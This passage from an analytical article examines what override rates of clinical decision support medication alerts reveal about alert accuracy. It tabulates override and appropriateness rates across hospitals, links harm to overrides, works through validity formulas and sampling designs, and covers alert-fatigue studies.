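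By contrast, intensive-care staff overrode 87.1% of alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients under the old system and 2.3% under the new one. For the new system, the study covered only alerts that told staff to avoid a drug altogether. Reviewers approved three of the 21 overrides they checked. The researchers suggest that staff followed these alerts because they suited individual patients well. If so, the low override rate reflected good alerts, which would also explain why the rare overrides were mostly mistakes.

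Some of the variation comes from small samples. Reviewers in that study found 18 of 41 dose alert overrides appropriate (43.9%), most of them for sedatives. A separate study of dose alerts in intensive care, which covered many of the same months, found 88.8% of overrides appropriate.

### Results by type of alert

The table shows override rates beside the share of overrides that reviewers approved. Most of the figures for intensive care and the teaching-hospital wards come from Poly and colleagues. The Saudi figures come from *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. The Medina row comes from *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023), which counted overrides and sorted the stated reasons but did not check whether the decisions were right.

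| Type of alert and setting | Override rate | Share of reviewed overrides found appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| **Allergy** | | |
| Boston clinics | 77.4% | 92% |
| Teaching-hospital wards | 81.9% | 96.5% |
| Intensive care, old system | 46.3% | 94% |
| Intensive care, new system | 83.6% | 83.4% |
| Two Saudi hospitals | 91.3% | 62.2% |
| **Duplicate drug** | | |
| Teaching-hospital wards | 51.9% | 98% |
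| Two Saudi hospitals | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| **Dose** | | |
| Intensive care, separate dose study | 93.0% | 88.8% |
| Two Saudi hospitals | 97.8% | 88.9% |
| **Drug interaction** | | |
| Boston clinics | 60.2% | 68.2% |
| Teaching-hospital wards | 68.2% | 62% |
| Intensive care, old system | 56.3% | 84% |
| Intensive care, new system | 91.9% | 82% |
| American health centre, most severe | 87.3% | 0.5% |
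| American health centre, other high-priority | 95.8% | 68.7% |
| Belgian hospital, very severe | 88.2% | 96.8% |
| Two Saudi hospitals | 97.3% | 83.9% |
| Medina hospital, 2020 | 92.2% | Not reviewed |
| **Age** | | |
| Boston clinics | 79.0% | 39% |
| Intensive care, old system | 87.1% | 57% |
| Intensive care, new system | 2.3% | 14.3% |
| **Kidney function** | | |
| Boston clinics | 78.2% | 29.4% |
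| Intensive care, old system | 74.4% | 27% |
| Intensive care, new system | 97.1% | 87.5% |
| Brigham wards, change dose | 100% | 90.5% |
| Brigham wards, avoid drug | 100% | 76.5% |

In the Boston hospitals' older software, the type of alert predicted whether reviewers would judge an override appropriate far better than the override rate did. Reviewers usually judged it right to override allergy and duplicate-drug alerts, and wrong to override kidney alerts. In the two intensive-care rows for interaction alerts, the override rate rose from 56.3% to 91.9% with the new system, while the share of appropriate overrides barely changed.

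In the two Saudi hospitals, prescribers overrode 91.3% of drug-allergy alerts, but the pharmacists approved only 23 of the 37 overrides they checked (62%). Even allowing for the small sample, this is well below the 92% in the Boston clinics. The pharmacists also approved 16 of 37 overrides in a separate category for newly recorded allergies, and 38 of 40 overrides of egg-allergy alerts, which mostly concerned childhood vaccines and nutritional emulsions. A hospital that switched off its allergy alerts because Boston's were mostly false alarms could therefore lose warnings that its own patients need.

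The reasons that prescribers gave in Medina cannot supply the information missing from that row, because they don't show what prescribers did afterward. Prescribers chose "will monitor as recommended" for 33% of overrides and "will adjust the dose as recommended" for 27%, so most of the overrides would seem responsible if prescribers did what they said. In Boston, prescribers who said they would monitor did so only about a third of the time, even among overrides that had passed the reviewers' first screening.

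Readers also need to check which of the two percentages a paper is quoting, because some papers confuse them. In their summary, Poly and colleagues give 63.4% as the lowest share of appropriate overrides for allergy alerts. In their table, that number is the rate at which doctors at a children's hospital overrode allergy alerts, and the lowest share of appropriate overrides is 83%. Alanazi and colleagues make the reverse mistake with the results from the teaching-hospital wards, presenting the shares of appropriate overrides as override rates. As a result, doctors appear to have overridden only 2.2% of the kidney alerts.

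### Why similar override rates led to opposite verdicts

The two severe-interaction studies differ most, with 0.5% of overrides appropriate in one and 96.8% in the other. Edrees and colleagues also report a combined figure of 45.4%, but it depends heavily on how they chose their cases. They reviewed all 193 overrides of the most severe alerts but only 371 of the 15,125 overrides of other high-priority alerts. The most severe alerts therefore made up a third of the reviewed cases but about 1% of all overrides. If the 371 were typical of their group, about 68% of all high-priority overrides were appropriate.

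The 0.5% has a different explanation, because the most severe group consisted of interactions that the health centre had previously designated as hard stops, which are alerts a prescriber cannot override. Experts had in effect already decided that nobody should prescribe these combinations, and reviewers who start from that position will reject nearly every override, whatever the prescriber's reason.

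In the Belgian study, a doctor who overrode a very severe alert had to type a reason and confirm it with a password. A pharmacist later read the reason, reviewed the case and decided whether to send the doctor a recommendation. The pharmacists sent one for 453 of 14,320 overrides (3.2%), and doctors accepted 79.2% of these recommendations. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* counts all overrides that did not lead to a recommendation as appropriate.

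That test is more lenient than a research review against fixed criteria. The hospital allotted half a full-time post to this and other medication checks, so pharmacists had to choose which cases to raise with a doctor. The review also came after a delay, so a doctor who had overridden an alert could have stopped one of the drugs or ordered an ECG before the pharmacist looked. According to the study, a low number of recommendations does not prove that the alerts were irrelevant.

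The Belgian software's wide time window accounts for another part of the gap. It triggered a warning whenever a doctor prescribed two interacting drugs within seven days of each other, even if the patient never took them together. Doctors routinely switch patients from one blood thinner to another around an operation, and each correct switch could set off a warning about bleeding. These alerts made up half of the total, and doctors usually overrode them with the reason "no concurrent therapy". Pharmacists found that the patient was on both drugs in only 88 of 8,159 cases. Doctors had given the same reason in those 88 cases, and accepted the pharmacist's advice in all of them.

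Another 32% of alerts concerned pairs of drugs that lengthen the QT interval, a stage of the heartbeat visible on a heart tracing. A long QT interval, corrected for heart rate (QTc), can lead to a fatal rhythm. The software issued alerts regardless of the patient's QTc, even when it was normal. Pharmacists sent advice for 3.7% of these overrides.

Removing both groups gives a rough idea of how much the design flaws matter. Pharmacists sent advice for 219 of the remaining 2,202 reviewed overrides, or about 10%. That is three times the overall rate, but pharmacists still sent no advice for the other 90%. The faulty rules therefore explain only part of the difference from the American study. The rest probably comes from the stricter American criteria and differences in the drug pairs on each hospital's list.

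The Belgian results for individual drug pairs are useful because the same pharmacists reviewed them all under the same arrangement.

| Drug pair | Override rate | Reviewed overrides that led to advice |
|---|---|---|
| Dabigatran with another blood thinner | 90.7% | 8 of 943 (0.8%) |
| Colchicine with a macrolide antibiotic | 92.9% | 2 of 74 (2.7%) |
| Valproic acid with a carbapenem antibiotic | 88.9% | 10 of 63 (15.9%) |
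| A drug broken down by the enzyme CYP3A4 with one that speeds up the enzyme | 92.4% | 19 of 107 (17.8%) |
| Droperidol or pimozide with a macrolide antibiotic | 43.4% | 0 of 57 (0%) |

Override rates for the first four pairs were within four percentage points of each other, but advice was about 20 times as common for the worst pair as for the best. The fifth pair had by far the lowest override rate, and the pharmacists found nothing to correct.

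Two reviews in the same Boston intensive-care units show more directly how reviewers' criteria can affect the share of overrides they approve. Most alerts in both reviews concerned the QT interval. In the larger review of the new system, pharmacists considered each patient's QTc from before the drugs were started, and approved 82% of overrides of interaction alerts. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides*, whose study period overlapped by several months, reports that reviewers approved none of 15. They rejected an override if the interaction put the patient at risk of harm, however rare that harm was.

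Under the rule about rare harms, it is inappropriate for a doctor to override the warning and give two such drugs to a patient with a normal heart tracing, even with daily monitoring. A reviewer who weighs the patient's actual risk could approve the same decision. The 15 cases were also unusual because staff had labelled the warnings "inaccurate", although a warning about a small but real risk is accurate. Both the criteria and the selection of cases pushed the share of overrides judged appropriate towards zero.

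### Harm after overrides

Records of harm can partly test these judgments. If reviewers' criteria identify risky decisions, adverse drug events should be more common after overrides judged inappropriate than after those judged appropriate. They were in all four studies below.

| Overrides reviewed | Events per 100 appropriate overrides | Events per 100 inappropriate overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, dose alerts | 1.3 | 5.0 |
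| Intensive care, five types of alert | 2.7 | 16.5 |
| High-priority interactions, where the patient received the drug | 4.3 | 9.4 |
| Brigham wards, kidney alerts | About 0.2 | About 4 |

The figures for kidney alerts are estimates from the reported percentages. Reviewers examined 600 overrides and judged roughly 100 of them inappropriate. EHRIntelligence reports five adverse drug events, four of them after inappropriate overrides, so one more event in either group would noticeably change that group's rate.

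Most inappropriate overrides did not lead to a recorded event. Even in the row with the highest rate of harm, more than 80 of every 100 caused no detectable harm.

Harm after an override does not prove that the prescriber made a mistake, because some patients need a drug that carries a risk and some of them will be harmed by it. In the intensive-care study of dose alerts, reviewers judged 88.8% of overrides appropriate. At the rates in the table, 100 typical overrides would lead to about 1.2 events after appropriate decisions and 0.6 after inappropriate ones. Two-thirds of the events would follow decisions that reviewers approved, because there were so many more of them.

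Edrees and colleagues found a different balance for high-priority interactions. Among 423 overrides after which the patient received the drug, there were 29 adverse drug events. The reported rates imply that about 20 followed inappropriate overrides and nine followed appropriate ones. The overall rate was 5.1 events per 100 overrides, counting all 564 reviewed, including those where the patient never received the drug. The sample had a far larger share of the most severe alerts than the health centre normally saw, so multiplying this rate by the centre's 15,318 overrides would give a misleading total.

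Patients in that study were only about twice as likely to suffer an event after an inappropriate override, compared with six times as likely in the intensive-care study of five alert types. Stricter criteria may be one reason. If reviewers label almost every override of a severe alert inappropriate, that group will include many patients whose risk was low, which narrows the difference. This explanation is uncertain because the two studies also covered different patients and drugs.

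The intensive-care study of five alert types tried to keep judgments about harm separate from judgments about overrides by having reviewers look for adverse events without knowing whether colleagues had approved the override. Harm was still difficult to establish. Of the 56 events they found, 52 were only possibly due to the drug, because seriously ill patients develop confusion or abnormal heart rhythms for many reasons. The study also counted a QTc above 500 milliseconds as an event, even if the patient had no symptoms, and this accounted for 36 of the events.

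In one case, a patient arrived with a QTc of 535 milliseconds, already past that limit. The patient was taking the HIV drug ritonavir and receiving quetiapine for agitation when staff overrode an alert and added trazodone, a sedating antidepressant. The patient went into cardiac arrest and died a few days later. The reviewers classed this as a possible adverse drug event because the patient's heart was at risk before anyone saw the alert.

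Sicker patients might receive more inappropriate overrides and also suffer more complications, which would make the overrides look more harmful than they were. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex and an organ failure score, the odds of an event after an inappropriate override were still about six times as high. These measures cannot capture everything that makes a patient frail. Poly and colleagues also report that inappropriate overrides were associated with 2.25 extra days in intensive care, but a longer stay gives staff more time to override alerts, so causation could run in either direction.

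The exact rates also need some caution. For appropriate overrides, Poly and colleagues list 2.0 events per 100 for interaction alerts, 0.6 for allergy alerts and none for age or kidney function alerts. Only dose alerts had a higher rate, and there were too few of them to raise the average to the published 2.74. Either the separate rates and the overall rate use different denominators, or one of them contains an error. For all five alert types, however, events were more common after inappropriate overrides.

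Like the Saudi review, these studies covered only overrides, so they could not detect harm from following a false alarm. Their follow-up was also short. The intensive-care reviewers stopped looking when the patient left hospital, which is probably too soon to detect the muscle damage that interactions with simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, can cause.

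## What an override rate implies about accuracy, worked through in numbers

The common argument that most alerts are wrong because users override most of them assumes that an overridden alert is a wrong alert. For that to be true, users must override alerts because they think the alerts are wrong, and they must be right. The Boston prescribers who overrode interaction alerts and promised to monitor the patient were not rejecting the warning. Those who overrode kidney alerts often did reject the warning, but reviewers usually thought they were mistaken. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) gives other reasons for overrides, including duplicate messages, known exceptions and alerts that appear at the wrong moment in someone's work.

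A high override rate can show that most alerts are wrong even if some of the overridden alerts were correct. If users override 90 of 100 alerts, more than 50 of those 90, or about 56%, must be wrong to guarantee that most of the 100 are wrong. If users override 52.6% of alerts, as in the Boston clinics, more than 95% of the overridden alerts must be wrong.

It is easier to defend the claim that a high override rate makes alerts ineffective than the claim that it shows they are inaccurate. Khan and Schnipper cite research in which users ignored up to 96% of alerts, and argue that this almost entirely defeats the alerts' purpose. That could be true even if every alert were correct, since an alert can't prevent harm if nobody acts on it. In *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), Singh, Gupta and colleagues, who work for Altitude, a company with a clinical recommendation system in use, object to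 treating high override rates as system failure at all. They treat each override as evidence of what a clinician prefers for a particular patient. Even on their account, some overrides reflect a clinician's inexperience with a treatment rather than a fault in the recommendation.

### The missing premise as a formula

Let *q* be the share of alerts that are valid, *a* the share of valid alerts that users override, and *b* the share of invalid alerts that users override. The override rate *r* combines overrides of both kinds of alert:

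r = qa + (1 − q)b

Solving for *q* gives:

q = (b − r) / (b − a)

Epidemiologists use the same algebra to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. Here, an invalid alert corresponds to the disease, and an override to a positive test.

Suppose the override rate is 90%. If users override 20% of valid alerts and 95% of invalid ones, then *q* is (0.95 − 0.90) / (0.95 − 0.20), or about 7%. If they override 85% of valid alerts and 100% of invalid ones, *q* is (1.00 − 0.90) / (1.00 − 0.85), or about 67%. The table shows both cases for 1,000 alerts.

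| | a = 20%, b = 95% | a = 85%, b = 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Valid alerts | 67 | 667 |
| Valid alerts overridden | 13 | 567 |
| Invalid alerts | 933 | 333 |
| Invalid alerts overridden | 887 | 333 |
| Override rate | 900 of 1,000 = 90% | 900 of 1,000 = 90% |

The popular argument's conclusion is correct in the left-hand column because users can tell good alerts from bad ones. In the right-hand column, users override almost every alert, even though two-thirds of the alerts are valid.

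If *a* equals *b*, users are equally likely to override valid and invalid alerts. The formula then divides by zero, and the override rate gives no information about *q*. This can also happen when the override rate is low. Singh and colleagues describe a hypothetical clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without evaluating them. For this clinician, *a* and *b* are both 5%, so the override rate would be 5% whether the system was excellent or useless.

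The override rate is an average of *a* and *b*, so it must lie between them. Suppose a manager thinks that staff override 10% of valid alerts and 80% of invalid ones. If the override rate is 90%, the manager must be wrong, because the formula would give a negative share of valid alerts. Edwards and colleagues advise analysts who try out a range of plausible values to discard such combinations.

### Where a and b come from

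To measure *a* and *b*, reviewers have to judge whether alerts are valid, and if they judge a representative sample, they get *q* directly. The formula therefore saves work only if they can measure *a* and *b* once and reuse them at another hospital or in a later year.

The values of *a* and *b* do not seem to carry over well from one site to another. In the Seoul sample, after reviewers counted re-entered orders as overrides, doctors had overridden 54% of valid alerts and 96% of invalid ones. At Vanderbilt, prescribers initially overrode 82% of the kidney-injury alerts. With Seoul's *a* and *b* and Vanderbilt's override rate, the formula gives an estimate that 33% of Vanderbilt's alerts were valid, but the nephrologists who read the charts put it at 80%. Vanderbilt's prescribers made 400 initial overrides and there were 96 false alarms, so they must have overridden at least 304 of the 391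 valid alerts (78%). Part of the mismatch is because the Vanderbilt figure counts first responses and the Seoul figure counts final orders. An analyst who took both rates from the published papers could easily miss this difference.

Small errors also change the estimate a lot when *a* and *b* are close. According to the first entries in Seoul's log, doctors overrode 50.0% of valid alerts and 52.5% of invalid ones. With the sample's logged override rate of 200 in 382, the formula correctly gives 7.3%. With the same *a* and *b*, one more override would change the estimate to −3%, and one fewer would change it to 18%. With the corrected figures, one more override only changes it from 7.3% to 6.7%.

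Uncertainty about *a* and *b* can make the result very imprecise even when the two are far apart. Edwards and colleagues describe a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. After correction for the test's errors, the estimate fell to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty arose because the study used to check the test included only 32 people without HIV. A hospital that estimates *b* from a few dozen invalid alerts would have the same problem.

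### What reviewing the overrides adds

Most chart reviews examine only overridden alerts. This narrows the possible values of *q* without settling it. In the Boston clinics, prescribers overrode 52.6% of alerts, and reviewers approved 53% of the overrides they checked. Suppose for the moment that the 53% represents all overrides, that an appropriate override means the alert was invalid, and that an inappropriate one means it was valid. Of every 1,000 alerts:

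- prescribers overrode 526, of which 279 were invalid and 247 valid
- prescribers accepted 474, which nobody reviewed

If all 474 accepted alerts were invalid, only the 247 were valid, or about 25%. If all 474 were valid, the total is 721, or about 72%. Checking more overrides would make these limits more precise but would not bring them closer together, because the gap between them is exactly the share of alerts that prescribers accepted.

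Accepted alerts are not always valid, because people also accept alerts to save time or because they trust the software. In Seoul, where reviewers checked, only 13 of the 27 alerts that doctors had not eventually overridden were valid. An answer near 72% therefore depends on the unchecked assumption that the accepted alerts were mostly valid.

The gap closes if users override everything, as they did with the kidney alerts on the wards at Brigham and Women's Hospital. Reviewers there judged the alerts separately from the overrides, so we can use their results to test the assumption that an appropriate override means an invalid alert. They judged 90.5% of the overrides of dose alerts appropriate, which would imply that 9.5% of those alerts were valid, but they found that 12.5% were. For alerts advising against a drug altogether, the assumption implies 23.5%, and the reviewers found 29.6%.

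The assumption held fairly well at the Brigham because most of the alerts there were plainly wrong. It is badly wrong when a warning is correct but the doctor has a good reason to proceed. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that all 40 egg-allergy alerts reviewed by pharmacists appeared in line with their rule, yet the pharmacists approved 38 of the overrides. That does not prove the alerts were valid, but it would be odd to call 38 of them errors. The assumption can also fail in the other direction, as with the false alarms at Vanderbilt about drugs that needed changing anyway.

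If some of the appropriate overrides in Boston followed valid alerts, both limits of the range would rise by the same amount. If half of the 279 did, the range would become 39% to 86%.

### Missed cases

Reviewing every alert, whether accepted or overridden, would not show how many problems the system missed. Two hypothetical hospitals use different systems, each of which checks 10,000 orders containing 200 real problems. Doctors at both hospitals override 25% of valid alerts and 95% of invalid ones.

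| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 400 | 100 |
| Valid alerts | 160 (40%) | 40 (40%) |
| Overrides of valid alerts | 40 | 10 |
| Overrides of invalid alerts | 228 | 57 |
| Override rate | 67% | 67% |
| Problems missed | 40 | 160 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 20% |

The two systems have the same override rate and the same share of valid alerts, but System B misses four times as many problems. If its developers removed 50 of its 60 false alarms, 80% of the remaining alerts would be valid and the override rate would fall to 39%, but its sensitivity would not change. A hospital that replaced System A with this version would lower its override rate by 28 percentage points but miss 160 problems instead of 40.

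Alerts also fail silently, and an alert that never appears produces no overrides. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes an alert at Brigham and Women's Hospital that reminded doctors to check thyroid function in patients taking amiodarone. It stopped working when someone changed the drug's internal identifier in another system. A reminder to screen children for lead stopped after someone edited its rule by mistake. The researchers found that failures of this type are especially hard to detect. In their survey of hospitals' chief medical information officers, 93% of respondents had experienced at least one malfunction of some kind. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine more cases from several organisations. Some faults produced false alarms,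 and others prevented alerts from appearing when they should have.

A system that learns from overrides can create such gaps itself. Singh and colleagues imagine an organisation whose clinicians have learned to refer too few patients to heart specialists. The clinicians keep overriding recommendations to refer, so the system makes fewer of them. Its override rate is low throughout, even as patients who needed a referral get worse. With no recommendation to override, the system has no evidence that its original recommendations were right.

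### Changes in the mix of alerts

A hospital's total override rate is an average over many types of alert, weighted by how often each appears, so it can change even when the rate for each type stays the same. Poly and colleagues list an override rate of 28.6% for duplicate-drug alerts in the Boston clinics, where these made up 33.1% of all alerts. If the clinics had stopped showing them, the total override rate would have risen from 52.6% to 64.5%. If the number of duplicate-drug alerts had doubled instead, the total would have fallen to 46.6%. In both cases, each type of alert still shown would be as accurate as before, and prescribers would override it at the same rate.

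The overall override rate can even fall when the rate for every type of alert rises, and vice versa. Suppose a clinic has equal numbers of allergy alerts, with an override rate of 77%, and duplicate-drug alerts, with a rate of 29%, so the overall rate is 53%. A year later, the rates have risen to 80% and 32%, but there are now three duplicate-drug alerts for every allergy alert, so the overall rate has dropped to 44%.

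Common alerts can also mask how often prescribers override rare ones. In the two Saudi hospitals, override rates for individual alert types ranged from 1.9% to 97.8%, but duplicate-drug alerts were so common that their rate of 94.7% largely determined the overall rate of 95.2%. Prescribers overrode 718 of the 1,455 alerts about newly recorded allergies. If they had overridden twice as many, which would have been nearly all of them, the hospitals' overall rate would have risen by less than 0.02 percentage points.

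An analyst can correct for most of this by reporting each alert type separately, or by calculating what the overall rate would have been if this year's rates had applied to last year's mix of alerts. Neither method helps if the mix changes within a type, for example if the same kidney alert starts to appear for much sicker patients.

### What a sudden change can signal

A sudden jump in overrides usually means that something has changed, and the date of the jump helps identify the cause. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 interruptive alerts at the Mayo Clinic over the first half of 2023. Eleven of these produced nearly half of all overrides. Overrides were stable for eight of the eleven and increased sharply for the other three.

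One of the three alerts warned staff that a patient's isolation precautions did not match the patient's infection. Its overrides rose sharply in April, mostly at one site. Technical staff found no error in the alert's logic and no change to it during the study, but the increase came at about the time Mayo stopped requiring everyone to wear masks against COVID-19. The researchers found other causes through interviews. The alert had been built for infection-control administrators and later modified to interrupt nurses, who did not think enforcing isolation was their job. The site also had many new nurses and unusually complex patients. The alert may have been right about many of the mismatches, and the researchers recommended sending it silently to the administrators.

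A manager looking only at override rates might not have noticed the three fast-growing alerts. Their override rate averaged 95.3%, almost the same as the 95.0% for the eight stable ones, but their number of overrides stood out. Plotting the number of alerts beside the override rate is also useful because the count falls to zero when an alert breaks and stops appearing.

Some jumps in the override rate do come from faulty software. One of the Brigham malfunctions was an upgrade that set off many spurious alerts, and users probably overrode many of them. But a rate that is already high has little room to rise. If users override 95% of valid alerts and 98% of invalid ones, and half the alerts are valid, the override rate is 96.5%. If a fault then made every alert invalid, the rate would rise by only 1.5 percentage points, to 98%.

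Users' comments may be more informative than the numbers. *Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and Ray, 2019) examined whether the explanations users typed when overriding alerts were related to malfunctions in the rules behind them. The number of comments on a rule did not predict a malfunction, but strongly negative comments were associated with one. An angry comment is therefore a good reason to inspect a rule, but it cannot show what share of that rule's alerts are wrong.

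### Sampling overridden, accepted and unalerted cases

To estimate accuracy, a hospital needs experts to review random samples from three groups: cases where doctors overrode an alert, cases where they accepted one, and cases where no alert appeared. The hospital can count the cases in each group from the log and use the reviews to estimate the share that involved real problems. Ideally, reviewers do not see the alert or the doctor's response, so that they judge all three groups by the same standard.

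Suppose a hospital handles 100,000 orders in a month, and the software raises one alert each on 10,000 of them. Doctors override 9,000 alerts and accept 1,000. The hospital reviews 1,500 orders.

| | Orders | Reviewed | Real problems found | Estimated problems in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert overridden | 9,000 | 300 | 60 (20%) | 1,800 |
| Alert accepted | 1,000 | 200 | 120 (60%) | 600 |
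| No alert | 90,000 | 1,000 | 10 (1%) | 900 |

An estimated 2,400 of the 10,000 alerts (1,800 + 600), or 24%, are valid. Pooling the reviewed alerts would give 180 of 500, or 36%, which is too high because accepted alerts make up 40% of the reviewed alerts but only 10% of all alerts.

The margin of error uses the same weights. Each group contributes its share of alerts squared, multiplied by p(1 − p)/n, where *p* is the proportion valid in its sample and *n* the number reviewed:

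0.9² × (0.2 × 0.8)/300 + 0.1² × (0.6 × 0.4)/200 = 0.000444

The square root is 0.021, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 4 percentage points. The share of valid alerts is therefore probably between 20% and 28%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the overridden alerts, so reviewing 440 of them and only 60 accepted ones would reduce the margin to about 3.6 points for the same amount of work. The margin accounts for chance in which alerts were sampled, but not for reviewers' mistakes.

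The samples also let us estimate the two quantities missing from the popular argument. Most of this hospital's alerts are indeed wrong, but doctors also overrode 1,800 of an estimated 2,400 valid alerts, so *a* is 75%. They overrode 7,200 of the 7,600 invalid ones, so *b* is about 95%.

Weighting matters most when results differ between the groups. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* sampled about twice as many overrides from the most frequent overriders as from other prescribers, but weighting would barely change its result because reviewers approved similar shares of both groups' decisions. Park and colleagues sampled common and rare alerts about equally, so weighting by drug could have changed their 7.3% figure.

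A hospital needs to select the cases it checks at random. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes Begg and Greenes's standard method, which applies the proportions found in checked cases to the unchecked ones, as the table does. This works only if the checked cases resemble the rest of their group, and cases that come from complaints or incident reports usually don't. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) addresses a similar problem with ratings of language models, where only a small percentage of users leave feedback and dissatisfied users are more likely to do so. Its method divides conversations into topics and weights each topic by its true share of use. The simplest version assumes that, within a topic, good and bad answers are equally likely to attract feedback. A hospital that selects cases at random doesn't need such an assumption.

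Sensitivity is the hardest quantity to estimate. In the example, the system caught 2,400 of an estimated 3,300 problems, or 73%. But the estimate of 900 missed problems is extrapolated from just ten found in a sample of 1,000 charts. The true number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 430 to 1,650, so sensitivity could be anywhere from 59% to 85%, even if the 2,400 is exact. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* warns that standard corrections perform poorly when reviewers find few missed cases. Skipping the third sample is worse, because no missed problems would be counted and sensitivity would appear to be 100%.

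A hospital can improve the estimate by reviewing a larger share of the orders most likely to contain missed problems. Suppose 9,000 of the 90,000 orders without alerts are for patients with failing kidneys, and 8% of those contain a problem, compared with about 0.2% of the rest. Reviewing 500 orders from each group and weighting the results by the groups' true sizes would cut the margin of error on the number of missed problems from about 550 to about 400, with the same total number of charts reviewed.

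## What changes an override rate while accuracy stays the same

The most useful evidence on how users' behaviour affects an override rate comes from studies that keep the alert the same while something else varies, such as how many other alerts the doctor has seen or how hard it is to dismiss a warning. Few of these studies reviewed charts, so readers usually have to infer from the study design whether users overrode more valid alerts, more invalid ones or both.

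### The number of alerts

*Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians' responses* (Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues, 2022) followed one alert at the University of California, Los Angeles, for three and a half years. The alert appeared whenever a patient's questionnaire answers suggested at least mild depression. The doctor could add a diagnosis, open guidance, record what had been done or, since the alert did not interrupt, simply carry on. The data covered 55,649 visits to 418 doctors.

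Doctors who had seen more than 720 alerts in the previous 90 days responded to about 20% of the depression alerts, compared with 39% for doctors who had seen fewer than 125. These figures are adjusted for the severity of the patient's depression and other factors. The effect of recent exposure was similar in a model that allowed for fixed differences between doctors, so the gap was not just because unresponsive doctors received more alerts. Doctors responded to 50–60% of the depression alerts each month until June 2019, when the average number of other alerts in the same visit doubled from 0.6 to 1.2. The response rate then fell gradually over many months.

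Because the trigger never changed, many of the extra alerts that went unanswered were probably valid. Some of those patients may still have received good care, since a doctor can treat depression without clicking on the alert.

Ancker and colleagues found a similar pattern among primary-care clinicians in New York. With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. The number of patients or visits a clinician handled in a year made no difference, which suggests that the burden came from the alerts rather than the amount of work.

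However, Ancker and colleagues cite an influential review that found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden, and a later study that also found none. Removing alerts has also had disappointing results. In January 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore stopped showing drug-interaction alerts of intermediate severity but kept the severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before and after the change, using orders that set off a single alert.

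| Type of alert | Alerts before | Accepted | Alerts after | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 19,217 | 2.1% | 4,461 | 3.9% |
| Duplicate drug | 18,544 | 7.7% | 23,290 | 7.7% |
| Allergy | 2,274 | 21.4% | 2,199 | 17.9% |
| Adverse reaction | 104 | 22.1% | 208 | 26.9% |
| Total | 40,139 | 5.8% | 30,158 | 8.0% |

The hospital had hoped staff would pay more attention to the remaining alerts. The total acceptance rate rose, but practically all of the rise came from the change in the mix of alerts. If staff had accepted each type at its old rate, the new mix would have produced the same 8.0%. Even the rise for interaction alerts may not reflect a change in behaviour, because the researchers could not separate severe from intermediate alerts in the earlier period. If staff had always accepted 3.9% of severe alerts and about 1.5% of the rest, the table would show the same rates.

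These findings conflict less than they seem to. Clinicians often accept so few drug alerts that adding more can hardly lower the acceptance rate. The typical clinician in Ancker and colleagues' study accepted 0.0% of drug alerts, while the response rate for the depression alert was high enough to fall substantially. Five months may also be too short for attention to recover, if it recovers as slowly as it declined in Los Angeles.

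The best evidence Ancker and colleagues cite on whether heavy alert volume makes people miss valid alerts is a chart review of alerts about warfarin, a blood thinner. The only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of non-critical alerts that appeared at the same time. If that is typical, higher volume mainly raises overrides of valid alerts, since users already override most invalid ones. The override rates for valid and invalid alerts then move closer together, and a manager can infer even less about accuracy from the overall override rate.

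### Repeats and familiarity

Repeating an alert can change a rate calculated per alert even if nobody's behaviour changes. *A Closer Look at the "Right" Format for Clinical Decision Support* describes an advisory that fired 1.12 times per patient before a redesign and 4.92 times afterwards. Users clicked its link 0.67 times per patient in both periods, so the click rate per firing fell from 60% to 14%. If every firing without a click were counted as an override, the override rate would have risen from 40% to 86%.

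People also tend to repeat their first decision. When clinicians in Ancker and colleagues' study overrode a drug alert and it reappeared for the same patient that year, they overrode the repeats 99.9% of the time, compared with 87.9% for reminders. Repetition therefore adds overrides whether the original alert was valid or invalid, and seeing a drug alert again almost never led clinicians to correct a mistaken override.

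It is less clear that people tire of an alert simply because it is familiar. *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (2012) tracked responses to an alert that asked doctors to refer patients to a clinical trial. According to Health Data Management's *Study*, a news report on the research, 178 doctors responded to about half of the alerts at first and to 35% in the 36th week. Ancker and colleagues looked for the same decline in six newly introduced reminders and found it in one, a flu vaccine reminder for older patients. By late in the season, many of those patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere, in which case the reminder had become less accurate and the doctors were right to respond to it less.

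### Different users, same alert

Sanford Health, an American hospital group, alerts doctors who prescribe certain anti-inflammatory painkillers to patients whose genes slow the breakdown of those drugs. The drugs can then build up and cause side effects such as stomach bleeding. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (Massmann, Petry and colleagues, 2025) reports how doctors in each specialty responded to 2,361 of these alerts.

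| Department | Alerts | Overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 75 | 4% |
| Inpatient | 462 | 14% |
| Orthopaedics | 371 | 31% |
| Family and internal medicine | 1,008 | 52% |
| Rheumatology | 112 | 57% |

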